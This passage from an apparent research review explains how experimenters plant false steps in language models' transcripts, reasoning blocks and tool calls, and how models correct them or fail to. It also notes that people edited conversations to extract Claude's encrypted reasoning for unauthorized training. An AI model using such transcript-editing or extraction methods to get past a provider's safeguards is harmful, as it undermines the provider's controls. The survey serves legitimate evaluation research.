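### What each position makes easy or hard

A template normally ends every message with a marker that closes the turn. To leave a message unfinished, the experimenter has to remove that marker, which Hugging Face's software does with the `continue_final_message` option. In the table's example, the model then has to supply a reason for refunding order 4471. It is unlikely to end the turn mid-sentence, and a correction would need an awkward break. If the planted text ends with a full stop, the model can easily end the turn, correct itself or call a tool. The correction rate for the same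 wrong step can therefore depend on where the experimenter cuts it off.

A second option, `add_generation_prompt`, adds the marker that opens a new assistant message. Using both options together causes an error. With the second option alone, a planted message at the end of the transcript stays closed, and the model writes a new assistant message instead of continuing the planted one. The option has no effect in templates that lack this marker, and Hugging Face gives Llama as an example.

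When the wrong step is in a finished past turn, the model can begin its next turn by admitting the mistake, but the user's message in between influences what it writes. A polite goodbye is the easy reply if the customer says "thanks", whereas asking which order the agent refunded draws attention to the error. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted past turns in which a model stated a preference it does not normally have, such as blockbuster games over indie games. They then used a fixed user message to ask for one final answer. That message gives every model the same opportunity to change its answer, but a customer's "thanks" would not invite a second answer in the same way.

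In an open reasoning block, the model can easily write "wait" and check the order number before it acts. Ending the turn immediately is hard because the model must first close the block and then write a reply or a tool call. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues cut off their planted reasoning mid-sentence, which forced the model to continue reasoning before it answered.

Once the reasoning block is closed, the model can correct a false step only by contradicting its reasoning in the visible reply or taking an action that doesn't follow from it. An experimenter could prefill the same false reasoning, ending at the same full stop, once with the block open and once with it closed. The difference in correction rates would indicate how much the chance to reason further helps the model correct the error.

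When a planted tool call succeeds, a confirmation usually follows, so the model can easily tell the customer that the refund has gone through. To repair the mistake, it has to make a call nobody requested. Whether it can reason about the result first depends on the model. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes "interleaved thinking", which lets Claude reason about a tool's result before its next step, and notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 does not support it.

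Some interfaces also let a developer force the model to call a tool. On Claude models that accept this setting, the response starts with the call and contains no reasoning. The model then can't begin by reporting the mistake or thinking about it, so a recovery test should let the model choose whether to call a tool. Tests on Claude Fable 5.1 have to do this because the interface rejects forced calls, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

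### Interfaces that refuse an unfinished message

Providers' rules limit which of these positions an experimenter can use. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* uses "prefill" only for assistant text at the very end of the transcript. Anthropic's documentation still recommended prefilling as a "powerful technique" in October 2025, but Claude 4.6 and later models reject it. Few Claude models that accept a prefill remain. By December 2026, Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5, and the replacements it recommends don't accept a prefill.

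On the models that accept a prefill, the interface treats extended thinking as off even if the request turns it on, and it returns no error. An unfinished-message test on Opus 4.5 therefore never includes a reasoning block.

The company that hosts a model may add its own limits, so an experimenter needs to check the host's rules as well as the model's. Databricks, a data company, offers Claude through its own service. One of its employees confirmed on the company's forum that the service rejected a request ending with an assistant message before it reached Claude.

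Software that works around a refused prefill can change the experiment. Since April 2026, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, the agent framework Agno has automatically added a user message when a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefills. Another framework, Mastra, has a *PrefillErrorHandler* that adds a hidden reminder containing the word "continue" after a refusal and tries again. In both cases the model receives a finished message followed by a prompt to go on, so the planted step has moved from the first position in the table to something close to the second. An experimenter who reads only the model's reply could easily miss this, but saving the exact request that reaches the provider would show it, along with any hidden formatting tags that might reveal the edit to the model.

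Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow much more control because the experimenter can run the model and change the template. Hugging Face's software can return the formatted transcript as text, so the experimenter can read exactly what the model will receive. For models on a server, the experimenter can switch off the marker for a new assistant message in a single request, according to an automated answer in *How to pass add_generation_prompt=False from client?*, a thread on the forum of the serving program vLLM. In *Add_generation_prompt and continue_final_message parameters*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Groq, a user reports that most providers accept both options described above. These sources are informal, so the experimenter should test the chosen server first.

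Even with open models, developers can't always prefill a response. Mastra lists an error in which a prefilled response is incompatible with thinking mode for Qwen models running on llama.cpp, a program for running models locally.

### Reasoning that cannot be edited

Claude's reasoning blocks are harder to alter than its visible messages. Each block has a signature that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable text is a summary, and on many models it is empty by default. When a developer sends a block back, the interface checks that Claude generated it and reconstructs the reasoning from the signature. The interface ignores any text the developer adds to an empty block. An experimenter therefore cannot edit Claude's reasoning block to claim that the customer wants order 4471 refunded.

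Newer Claude models also restrict edits to the text around the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that a reasoning block is sent back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced it because people could edit a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, then use that reasoning to train other models without permission.

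This check allows new messages at the end, but swapping two digits in an earlier tool call invalidates every reasoning block after it. By default, the interface then rejects the request. The developer can instead have the interface drop the invalid blocks, and the model continues without seeing them.

Suppose the refund agent is one of these models. Message 5, the refund call, may have its own reasoning block, which Claude wrote before it made the correct call. If the experimenter changes the call and keeps the block, the transcript will contain hidden reasoning about order 4417 followed by a refund of order 4471. That mismatch would be a clue to the mistake, and the experimenter can't read the whole block or edit the clue out of it. A cleaner approach is to delete all the reasoning blocks and keep the visible text and tool calls. Anthropic suggests doing this to get a rejected request through.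 The experimenter should also delete the blocks from the version without a mistake. Otherwise the two versions will also differ in how much reasoning the model can see.

There is one way to give a Claude model reasoning it did not write. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5 and earlier models, although those models can't read Fable 5.1's blocks. An experimenter could run Opus 5 until it makes a mistake, then have Fable 5.1 continue the unedited conversation. The reasoning would be off-policy for Fable 5.1 and would fit the mistake, but the experimenter couldn't choose the mistake.

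Other models lose their earlier reasoning automatically. Claude Haiku models up to 4.5, Sonnet models before 4.6 and Opus models before 4.5 keep reasoning only for the current turn. Anthropic counts a series of tool calls and results as one assistant turn, so the reasoning lasts while the agent works and disappears when the user writes again. Later models in these families keep reasoning from earlier turns by default.

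The same rule in an open model's template would spoil a test that plants false reasoning in a past turn. The template would delete the planted text before it reached the model, so the model would appear to recover perfectly from the mistake.

### Which models remain testable

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found 22 models that accepted their edits through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. They kept the eight that had enough stable preferences for their tests. For closed models that don't accept planted reasoning, they turned reasoning off, began the visible reply with a tag that looks like the start of a reasoning block, and wrote the false reasoning after it.

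The model then continues as if it were thinking, but the text is in the visible reply. The model may treat this text differently from its usual reasoning. Comparing an open model with a real reasoning block to a closed model with a visible tag therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text's position. The visible tag also fails on Claude 4.6 and later, because a reply that starts with an open tag is an unfinished assistant message.

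On those Claude models, false reasoning can only go into the visible text of a finished turn. For example, the text might state that the account check has confirmed that order 4471 belongs to the customer. The model can't continue that text and can only respond to it in a new message, after any reasoning it does first.

### How much position can matter

Experiments on tool failures suggest how large the effect of position can be. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same information about a failed call in different places. The results are only indirect evidence about planted mistakes, because the researchers varied how the model learned of a failure, and the failed call was not always a mistake. Sometimes the service was temporarily down and the right response was to repeat the call.

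The other failures needed a different response. The model had to correct an invalid argument, or stop and tell the user if it lacked permission. Woo and colleagues compared five forms of delivery.

| Form | Failed call and its result | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the preceding user message, or in a new one if the last message left is not the user's |
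| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

The note named the failed call, its arguments and the error. The guidance was one sentence on what to do next, so the scores measure how well the models followed advice, not how well they diagnosed the failure themselves. The wording was identical in C2, C3 and C4. The models ran on deterministic software, so chance variation between runs could not explain the differences.

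The form strongly affected whether Llama models stopped. When the failure was impossible to fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original transcript (C0), 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. In follow-up tests, Llama-3.1-8B still stopped in none of 60 cases even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed exchange.

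One possible explanation is that C2 leaves the model just after the user's original request, where it would normally make its first tool call. Woo and colleagues conclude only that turn structure matters in this setting and make no claim about what happens inside the model.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping the failed exchange and how much from opening a new turn. C4, which has the new turn but not the exchange, scored 3.8 points below C3 on average across the seven models in the smaller group. Woo and colleagues had decided in advance to treat scores within 5 points of each other as equivalent. But the comparison could miss a severe failure in one model, because if that model failed completely on one of the three kinds of error, the seven-model average would fall by only 4.8 points.

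The other models changed much less. C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points in the smaller group and 5.3 in the larger one, but without the two Llama models that had the stopping problem, C3 trailed by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3. On failures inserted into recordings of real coding sessions, C3 was clearly better than C2 for only one of the two models tested, Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 57.8% with C3 and 45.6% with C2. Those recordings came from only six sessions.

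In a planted-mistake test, a user message after the planted call and result is therefore part of the experimental condition, even if it doesn't mention the mistake. Leaving it out of one version of the test could change the recovery rate of a model like Llama-3.1-8B for reasons unrelated to the mistake.

Woo and colleagues then built C3 into the software that runs the model and tested it on two public benchmarks. On ToolMaze, which tests agents with failing tools, it raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults. On tasks with one kind of explicit fault, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%. The software had to recognise each failure from its text and gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, so better recognition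 might have increased the gain. Pass rates rose by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points when the guidance came from a separate program that knew the exact type of each fault.

On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 multi-turn tasks with both visible failures and silently corrupted data, the change had no measurable effect (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). Loud/Quiet scores the final state after a whole task, while C3 changes only the model's next step after a failure, which may not be enough to improve the final state.

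## Does it matter whose turn the mistake appears in?

Language models correct an error far more often when it appears in a user's message than when it appears in their own turn. Tsui tested 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length before answering and found that, on average, they corrected errors 64.5% less often when the errors were in their own turn. It is less clear how much of this drop comes from the "assistant" label, because moving an error also changes other features of the transcript.

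### The same error in two turns

Each item in Self-Correction Bench is a question with a wrong answer or a flawed solution. In the internal condition, the error opens the assistant's message and the model continues from there. In the external condition, the error follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new assistant message. Tsui's example is an item that pairs the question 1 + 1 with the answer 3. The model ends its turn without adding anything when the 3 is in its own message, but replies that the answer is 2 when the 3 is in the user's message.

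The benchmark combines the three datasets described earlier: SCLI5 (trivial questions), GSM8K-SC (maths problems with errors written for the dataset) and PRM800K-SC (recorded maths errors). Tsui had each model write its most likely continuation, up to 1,024 tokens, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the final answer with the correct one. A model succeeds if it reaches the right answer, even if it never admits the mistake.

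The self-correction blind spot is

$$B = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{int}}}{A_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $A_{\text{int}}$ is the share of items the model answers correctly with the error in its own turn, and $A_{\text{ext}}$ is the share with the error in the user's message. If $A_{\text{ext}}$ is zero, Tsui sets $B$ to zero. One model answered 36.3% of the GSM8K-SC items correctly in the internal condition and 55.6% in the external one, so its blind spot is

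$$1 - \frac{0.363}{0.556} = 0.347$$

or about 35%. A blind spot of 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. A negative value means that it does better with errors in its own turn than with errors from the user.

The model in this calculation is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Tsui trained further on examples of self-correction. The original version scored 1.9% and 65.2%, which gives a blind spot of 97%.

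The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models. The last column gives the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn.

| Dataset | Error in own turn | Error in user's message | Own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot varies a lot between models. On PRM800K-SC it was 32% for Llama-3.3-70B and 97% for Mistral-Small-24B. But Llama's figure is lower partly because it corrected only 36% of errors from the user, compared with Mistral's 50%. The blind spot is a ratio, so readers need a model's accuracy on both the user's errors and its own to know how good it is at correcting them.

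Tsui also found blind spots of 53% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41% in Claude Sonnet 4, two older closed models that accepted a prefill. Four open models had an average blind spot of 63% on tests of logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. A higher token limit and more random sampling did not change the conclusions. All these figures are for planted errors. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models still missed most of them.

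### Label, position or the chance to stop

Moving the error changes its role label, its position, and what the model can do next. The model can end its turn in the internal condition but has to write a reply in the external one, where the obvious reply to a user's wrong answer is to comment on it. Also, the question and the error are in the same message only in the external condition.

A boundary between messages can change a model's behaviour even when the role label stays the same. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied the position, role and text label of instructions separately in 14 open models while keeping the wording fixed. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. That share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points when the instructions were in separate messages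 with the same role.

Laddha and colleagues also found that role has an effect when position is held constant. They placed an operator's instruction first in the transcript, either in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss models) or as labelled text in a user message. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a file, every model followed the instruction less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. Developers would expect the opposite, since system messages are supposed to have priority. These results show that neither role nor position can be ignored, but the study tested instructions rather than errors, so it can't show how to divide Tsui's 64.5% between the two.

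A cleaner version of Tsui's test would end both transcripts with the same user message, such as a request for the final answer. The error would then be in either a finished assistant turn or an earlier user message, and the model would start a new turn in both cases.

### Why a model leaves its own error alone

The effect of "Wait" is the simplest evidence that models often have the knowledge they need. The word contains no information about the error, yet it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less.

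The result does not explain why the models failed to correct the errors without "Wait". Adding the word makes it unnatural for the model to end its turn, and the text after it usually revises something. Tsui's datasets also contain only errors, so they can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several public training sets. The median example contained none in five ordinary instruction datasets and 170 in OpenThoughts3, which consists of output from reasoning models. A model trained on polished answers gets few examples of an assistant turn that begins with a mistake and then corrects it.

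To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from another such dataset, Mixture-of-Thoughts. More than 98% of the traces were not about maths, but the average blind spot on the three datasets still fell by 76%. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy when the error was in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

Part of the fall in the blind spot came from lower accuracy on errors from the user, which dropped from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same dataset, rather than from better self-correction. Had that accuracy stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. Most of the improvement still reflects better self-correction, which is good evidence that training affects it. It is harder to say which feature of the traces caused it. Tsui attributes a large share of the reduction to the error-correction content, but notes that the rest of the text also eliminates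 wrong options, which resembles self-correction.

Tsui also looked for the difference inside the models. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activations. He recorded the activations at the last token of each error in both conditions and calculated the average difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{int}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{ext}}\right)$$

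Here $h^{(i)}_{\text{int}}$ and $h^{(i)}_{\text{ext}}$ are the activations for item $i$ in the internal and external conditions, and $N$ is the number of items. Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. He gave the model an error in its own turn and subtracted a multiple of $d$ at one layer, a technique called steering. The text stayed the same, but the activations became more like those for an error in a user's message.

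With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K-SC, subtracting three times $d$ raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Tsui calculated $d$ from GSM8K-SC alone and used it on all three datasets in two models. At this strength, it worked significantly better than a random change in five of the six model-dataset pairs, all except Qwen2.5-7B on SCLI5, where the blind spot was already small.

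This is strong evidence that the internal difference between the two conditions helps cause the failure. It is not the whole cause, because 25.8% is still far below the 65.2% the same model reached when the errors came from the user. Tsui also calculated the direction from two conditions that differ in both role and position, so it has the same ambiguity as the original test. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) provides some evidence that models mark their own messages in a way that doesn't depend on position, since the marking remained after token positions were matched.

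"Wait" seems to work differently, since it hardly moved the activations along $d$. Its effect was equivalent to subtracting $0.09d$ in Llama and $0.01d$ in Qwen. A model can therefore start correcting its own errors without first representing them as someone else's.

### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length had small or negative blind spots. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained on 600,000 examples that include self-correction, scored 91.6% on GSM8K-SC with errors in its own turn and 88.9% with errors from the user. The 8B version still had a blind spot of 49% on SCLI5, so this training does not always remove the problem.

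Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because a setting in the chat template turns their thinking mode on or off without changing their weights. The table shows their average accuracy on the three datasets when the error is in the model's own turn.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking off, then "Wait" | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
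| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

With thinking off, these models clearly didn't fail for lack of ability. Tsui's explanation is that the template puts the model into one of two trained patterns of behaviour, and only one of them includes frequent self-correction. Thinking mode also gives a model more chance to solve the problem again, which could explain some of its advantage. But this is probably not the main factor, because with thinking off, a single "Wait" brought three of the four models to about the same accuracy as thinking mode.

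Whether a model has a blind spot therefore depends on the mode it runs in, so experimenters should report which mode they used. The 64.5% average is a poor guide to agents that run with reasoning on.

### A theory that does not explain the gap

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They consider how a small disturbance in a model's activations grows or shrinks as it writes more tokens, and summarise this growth with a number $\rho$, the spectral radius of a product of matrices. They claim that a blind spot exists if and only if $\rho \geq 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers self-correction if and only if

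$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $\kappa$ is the relative size of the disturbance that the word causes.

The two claims contradict each other. The threshold is positive only when $\rho$ is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot. When $\rho$ is 1.31, Petrova and Vejsiu's estimate for Llama-3-8B, the threshold is negative and every word would pass it. They concede that the threshold excludes nothing when $\rho \geq 1$. They use $\rho = 0.95$ to explain why "Wait" works, but their first claim implies that there is no blind spot at that value.

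The theory also fails to distinguish the two conditions in Self-Correction Bench. Its proof treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in the model's activations, but Tsui put both errors in the transcript as fixed text.

The reported measurements are also inconsistent. One table gives blind spots of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4% for four language models, an average of 35.7%. Another gives 64.5% for what the paper describes as the same four models, and that figure is exactly Tsui's average for 14 different models. The paper therefore adds no usable evidence about why the blind spot exists.

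### Repeating the claim under another role

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the error in the model's own turn and added a second copy elsewhere. The error was a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a tagged "thought". Every version of the transcript ended with the same request to audit the reasoning so far and correct any wrong intermediate result. They tested nine models on school-level maths and two kinds of logic puzzle, in 12 combinations of model and task type with 30 tasks each.

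In the baseline version, the claim appeared only in the thought. The other four versions repeated it word for word in a user message, in a user message that began with "Wait," in the result of a calculator tool, or in a system message between tags labelled "memory". The software checked that the copies were identical. Chen and colleagues then measured how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The table shows the results for three of the 12 combinations.

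| Second copy of the claim | Qwen2.5-72B, maths | Llama-3.3-70B, maths | Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User message with "Wait," | 40.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| User message | 43.3% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Calculator result | 43.3% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| System message, "memory" tags | 70.0% | 86.7% | 76.7% |

At least one of the four placements significantly increased explicit correction in 10 of the 12 combinations, with significant increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. The effect remained significant in nine combinations after adjustment for the number of comparisons. In the two combinations without a significant effect, the models already rejected the claim in 77% and 67% of baseline cases, which left less room for improvement. Each combination had 30 tasks, so one task changes the rate by 3.3 points, and small differences between placements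 are weak evidence that one works better than another.

Chen and colleagues also filtered the tasks. They first let each model continue for two turns without asking it to audit, and kept only the tasks in which it failed to correct the claim. The rates therefore apply to cases that were already difficult for that model and don't estimate how often it misses errors in general.

Repeating a claim could itself draw attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested placing the second copy in another "thought" in the assistant's turn. Qwen2.5-72B then rejected the maths claim in 23.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% when the copy was in the system message. So repetition just before the audit request does not explain most of the effect, at least for this model and task type.

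### A boundary or a role tag

Putting a claim in a system message gives it a clear boundary as well as a new role. Chen and colleagues separated the two by putting the second copy in different wrappers, again using Qwen2.5-72B on maths. The first three wrappers mark where the claim begins and ends without giving it a role. The last row of the table is from a follow-up test in which the claim was inside a system message, between tags with a nonsense name.

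| Wrapper around the second copy | Explicit correction |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| Square brackets | 33.3% |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Tags named "x" | 40.0% |
| System message, tags named "memory" | 70.0% |
| System message, tags named "xqzy" | 30.0% |

A plain boundary raised the rate by 17 to 23 points. The system message with "memory" tags added another 30 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the role tag, but the follow-up test makes that doubtful, because the system message did no better than a plain boundary when a nonsense name replaced "memory". Other meaningful names gave rates in between, from 50.0% for "note" to 63.3% for "retrieved".

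The extra 30 points therefore depend on the word "memory", either alone or in combination with the system role. To tell which, an experimenter would have to use "memory" tags without changing the role. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the word has the decisive effect, which fits poorly with their broader conclusion that self-correction depends mainly on the role label.

The chat template can also change a message's intended role. Gemma-3 has no tool role, so its template dropped the calculator result and turned the system message into a user message. Its rate was 96.7% for both "memory" and an ordinary user message. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that isn't first, so an experimenter could not add a late "memory" message to that model's transcript.

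### Rejecting the claim or getting the right answer

Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. In the maths baseline, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases but answered 76.7% correctly. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected it and still answered 70.0% correctly. The models apparently recomputed the value and ignored the one in the thought.

The second copy made little difference to these final answers. With the copy in "memory" tags, Qwen's accuracy rose to 80.0% and Llama's fell to 56.7%. Llama was most accurate, at 86.7%, with the calculator result, although it explicitly rejected the claim in only 3.3% of those cases. None of the eight differences from the baseline was statistically significant. A sample of 30 tasks could easily miss a moderate effect, but the large gains in explicit correction did not bring similar gains in accuracy.

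Chen and colleagues argue that the models lack "addressability", meaning that they have not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as a separate claim they can reject. They found that general warnings about errors in earlier thoughts helped little. However, their scoring may exaggerate the difference. A second copy gives the model a source it can name, as in "the memory is incorrect", and the judge gives credit for that kind of statement but not for replacing 96 with 80 without comment.

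These results can also be compared with Tsui's, since both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B on school-level maths. In Tsui's test, the model reached the right answer in 27.5% of cases when the error was in its own turn and about 88% when it was in the user's message. In Chen and colleagues' test, it did so in 70.0% of cases when the false claim was only in its own turn and 80.0% when a user message contained a copy. Chen and colleagues' model always started a new turn after a request to check its work, whereas Tsui's continued directly from the error. This suggests that a new turn and a request to check could remove much of the gap in final answers. The comparison is rough, because Chen and colleagues' false claim was a single intermediate value, while Tsui's planted reasoning had already reached a wrong answer.

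By contrast, in another test by Chen and colleagues, the location of a false claim strongly affected the model's final answer. They took maths tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, planted a false claim and checked whether the model adopted it as its final answer. It did so in 83% of cases when the claim was in its own thought, but in at most 3.3% when the claim came from a user, a tool or "memory". The 83% is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% of correct answers in the baseline, though the tasks and prompts were different.

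### From maths answers to tool calls

Together, the two studies suggest that an agent that leaves a planted mistake alone in its own turn may still know how to correct it, and may do so if the mistake is presented elsewhere. The studies do not show that the assistant label by itself causes the failure, or that changing the label would lead an agent to correct more of its actions.

Almost all of Chen and colleagues' tasks are maths and logic problems, in which a model can recover by calculating the answer again. Recalculating doesn't reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as a mistaken refund. The agent has to deal with that action specifically, so the explicit correction they measured may matter more for agents than it does in maths, although it doesn't itself undo the action.

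*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from tool use. Models rated code changes and computer actions, and tended to judge the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in an earlier assistant turn than when it appeared in a user's message. They gave their ratings in a new turn, so the chance to end an unfinished message can't explain this result. But they only had to judge the action, not undo it.

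Tsui suggests that systems with several agents could reduce the blind spot by passing one agent's output to another as a user message, so that the second agent sees the mistake as someone else's. This might help, but a system could lose the benefit if it tells the second agent to trust the first. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to treat "memory" as true and not to verify it, the share of false claims it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%.

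Tool results are also an uncertain way to make a mistake look external. Putting the false maths claim in a calculator result raised explicit correction by 27 points for Qwen2.5-72B but by only 3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Experimenters who want a version in which the mistake has another author should therefore not assume that all non-assistant roles have the same effect. In the refund example, this version and the planted-mistake version should end with the same user message, such as a request to finish the customer's case, so that the model starts a new turn in both.

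## Do models recover from a corrupted chain of thought?

Reasoning models usually recover from a single wrong step in an otherwise sound chain of thought. They do much worse after a long passage of reasoning that is about a different question or reaches a wrong answer. Most of the evidence comes from maths, science, logic and coding questions, so it is weaker evidence about agents whose reasoning leads to a tool call.

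### Open and closed blocks

To corrupt a chain of thought, the experimenter writes a false or useless passage in an open reasoning block, either at the start or after some of the model's own reasoning. In symbols,

$$(q, r, e) \to (\tilde c, \tilde a)$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ is the model's own reasoning so far (empty if the passage comes first), $e$ is the planted passage, $\tilde c$ is the rest of the reasoning and $\tilde a$ is the answer. An untouched run continues from $(q, r)$ alone. The difference in accuracy between the two is the cost of the planted passage.

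If the experimenter closes the reasoning block after $e$, the model must write $\tilde a$ without reasoning further, so the test measures recovery less than it measures how much the answer depends on the text.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters finished chains that ended with a line such as "The answer is X". The models' answers tended to follow that line rather than the steps before it. Corrupting a middle step while leaving the last line intact may therefore show no effect, even if the model needed that step when it first wrote the chain. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by deleting everything after the corrupted step.

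### What an unchanged answer means

The early experiment by Lanham and colleagues also measured dependence on the chain of thought. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and reasoned in its visible reply. They collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice tasks. A second model rewrote one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake. Once the chain was complete, they asked for the most likely answer in a new user message.

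They then measured how often the answer stayed the same. If $m(x)$ is the share of unchanged answers when the mistake comes a fraction $x$ of the way through the chain, their score is the area over the curve:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(x)\,dx$$

A score of 0 means the answer never changed. Scores ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, to 0.52 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

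An unchanged answer may mean that the model corrected the mistake, or that its answer never relied on the reasoning. On ARC Easy the second explanation is more likely, because the model scored 96% both with and without a chain of thought. On AQuA it scored 43% with a chain of thought and 28% without. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links how much a chain of thought affects the answer to how difficult the task is.

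A third explanation applies to multiple-choice questions, where a model can carry the error through and still get the right answer by picking the option closest to its result. In one AQuA example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, but 7.2% was closer and would have been correct even though the model hadn't fixed the error.

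Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some of the others may have been harmless and left the answer unchanged. Some answers might also have changed even without a mistake, because the model regenerated the rest of the chain.

### One wrong number, three outcomes

The experimenter has to score the reasoning and the answer separately to tell whether a model corrected a planted error or didn't use the reasoning that contained it. Suppose a customer returns three kettles at $38 each and the shop deducts a $14 fee, so the correct refund is 3 × 38 − 14 = $100. The experimenter plants "3 × 38 = 104" in the open reasoning block.

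| Outcome | Rest of the reasoning | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | "Wait, 3 × 38 is 114, not 104. 114 − 14 = 100." | "The refund is $100." |
| Silent re-derivation | "104 − 14 = 90." | "3 × 38 = 114, and 114 − 14 = 100, so the refund is $100." |
| Propagation | "104 − 14 = 90." | "The refund is $90." |

A grader who checks only the reply scores the first two outcomes the same. In the last two, someone who read only the reasoning would expect a $90 refund.

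In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer were each correct. They had GPT-5 write an arithmetic error for each question in GSM8K and in MATH500, a harder set, and tested four open models. Three were R1-Distill models, smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, these three models reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases.

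Qwen3-4B corrected far more of the errors in the reasoning, 42.7% on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. In another 20.1% of cases on GSM8K and 10.8% on MATH500, only its final answer was right.

Phan and colleagues call a correction explicit if the reasoning ends with the right result. That definition would cover a model that writes "114 − 14 = 100" and never mentions the false value, 104. Checking whether a model rejected the false value in words requires a judge that looks for such a statement, like the one Chen and colleagues used when they moved false claims out of the model's thoughts.

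Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They tested two other explanations, that the models had memorised the answers and that they ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. The pattern persisted when the researchers used newly written problems, hid the question, or required the reply to begin with "Based on my thinking above". These checks make memorisation unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against solving the problem again, because a line like "3 × 38 = 104" still contains the numbers needed to redo the calculation.

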